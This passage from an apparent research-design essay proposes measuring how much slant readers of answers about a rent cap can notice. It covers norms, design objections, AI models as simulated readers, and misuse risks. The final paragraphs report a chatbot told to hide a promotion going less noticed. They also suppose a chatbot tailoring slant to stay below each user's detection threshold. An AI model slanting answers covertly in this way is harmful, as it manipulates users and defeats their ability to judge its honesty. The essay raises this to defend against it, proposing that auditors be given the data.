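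The direct question also gets more information from each participant than the forced choice. According to Lesmes and colleagues, thresholds estimated from yes-or-no judgments vary only 25% to 50% as much as those from the same number of forced-choice trials. They found that about 25 judgments were enough to estimate one person's visual threshold reasonably well. Few people would read 25 answers about rent, but having each participant judge five or six would still reduce the number of people needed.

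### Separating norms from beliefs

The sample so far sorts people only by their own opinions. To study norms, the researchers would also ask each person what share of the people around them support the cap, and whether those people would see two reasonable sides to the question. Some participants, like the dissenting tenant, will disagree with a view that their community takes for granted. Sorting participants by both their own opinion and their community's norm gives four groups. The table shows invented thresholds for each group, measured in steps, for an answer that favours the cap.

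| Reader's own view | Community takes the cap for granted | Community is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the cap | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Opposes the cap | 2.3 | 1.5 |

In these figures, supporting the cap raises the threshold by 1.2 steps, and living in a community that takes the cap for granted raises it by 0.8. A researcher who compared only the top-left and bottom-right groups would find a gap of 2 steps and might attribute all of it to belief.

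Dissenters are hard to find. If one member in ten privately opposes the cap, the researchers must survey 2,900 people anonymously to recruit 290 dissenters. Dissenters may also be unusual in other ways, such as being better informed or more argumentative, so even this comparison would not prove that norms cause the difference.

For stronger evidence, the researchers could randomly choose who learns what their group thinks. Before reading the answer, half the members of a tenants' association would see the results of a real poll of the membership, and the other half would see a poll on an unrelated subject. Tankard and Paluck's work on same-sex marriage suggests that such information can change what people think the norm is. If the threshold rises among those who learn that nearly everyone supports the cap, the perceived norm has probably made the slant harder to notice.

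But a poll is also evidence about the cap, so it could persuade some readers that the cap works. The researchers should ask a random subset of readers for their own opinion right after they see the poll. If the average opinion has moved, the poll may have changed the threshold through belief as well as through the norm. The researchers should not respond by excluding people whose opinions changed, since that would again compare groups that random assignment did not create.

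One poll may do little to change perceptions formed over years of living among people who agree. A small effect could therefore mean either that norms matter little or that the poll barely changed what participants thought the norm was. Asking participants again what they think others believe would help distinguish these explanations.

### Objections to the design

*No neutral answer exists.* Giving equal numbers of points for and against the cap is only one idea of balance, and an economist or a tenant might choose another. The design needs only a fixed point of comparison, which fits the definition of bias as a relation between two ways of reporting. If the reference answer actually leans one step towards the cap, some complaints about it will be justified, so the false-alarm rates will be misleading. The thresholds will change less, since they measure how far an answer must move from the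 reference before people can tell the two apart. Supporters and opponents of the cap could each write a reference answer, and the researchers could check whether the results depend on which one they use.

The objection is stronger when the evidence heavily favors one side. For example, an answer about measles vaccines that gave five points for each side would mislead people. The design suits disputes about values and trade-offs. On factual questions, the reference should be the most accurate answer, even if one audience thinks it is slanted.

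Replacing the human readers with AI models would cost almost nothing, but the models that Shen and colleagues tested were poor at estimating how far people's beliefs would move. Most either consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the change. Without information about the participants, GPT-4o underestimated changes by 1.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 overestimated them by 2.8. A bias of that size is larger than the effect of one step in the invented example.

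Averaging over more simulated readers would not remove such a bias. The models also tended to predict best when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the participant's profile. Shen and colleagues attribute this to more overt persuasion in those cases. The models may therefore be least reliable for mild slant, where the thresholds matter most.

Newer models may predict the thresholds better, which researchers can test by collecting the predictions before the human results are known. If the predictions are accurate for several topics and audiences, researchers could use the models to choose which strengths of slant to test and to extend the results to similar topics. Until then, the models are more useful for finding confusing passages in the draft answers.

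Publishing a threshold would tell manipulators how much slant is likely to go unnoticed. Part of this risk already exists. In the bookshop experiment, a simple instruction to hide the promotion cut the share of people who reported bias, though it also made the chatbot less persuasive. Manipulators who stay below a threshold would also have less influence. In the invented example, keeping to 1.5 steps moves opinion by 3 points, while the full five steps would move it by 10.

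The limit is weaker for a chatbot with access to its users' opinions. It could give opposed users 1.5 steps of slant and aligned users 3.5, and repeat this over many conversations. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing only broad ranges for the thresholds and giving the exact figures and test answers to regulators and outside auditors. Auditors could also look for slant below the threshold by comparing the answers given to different users.
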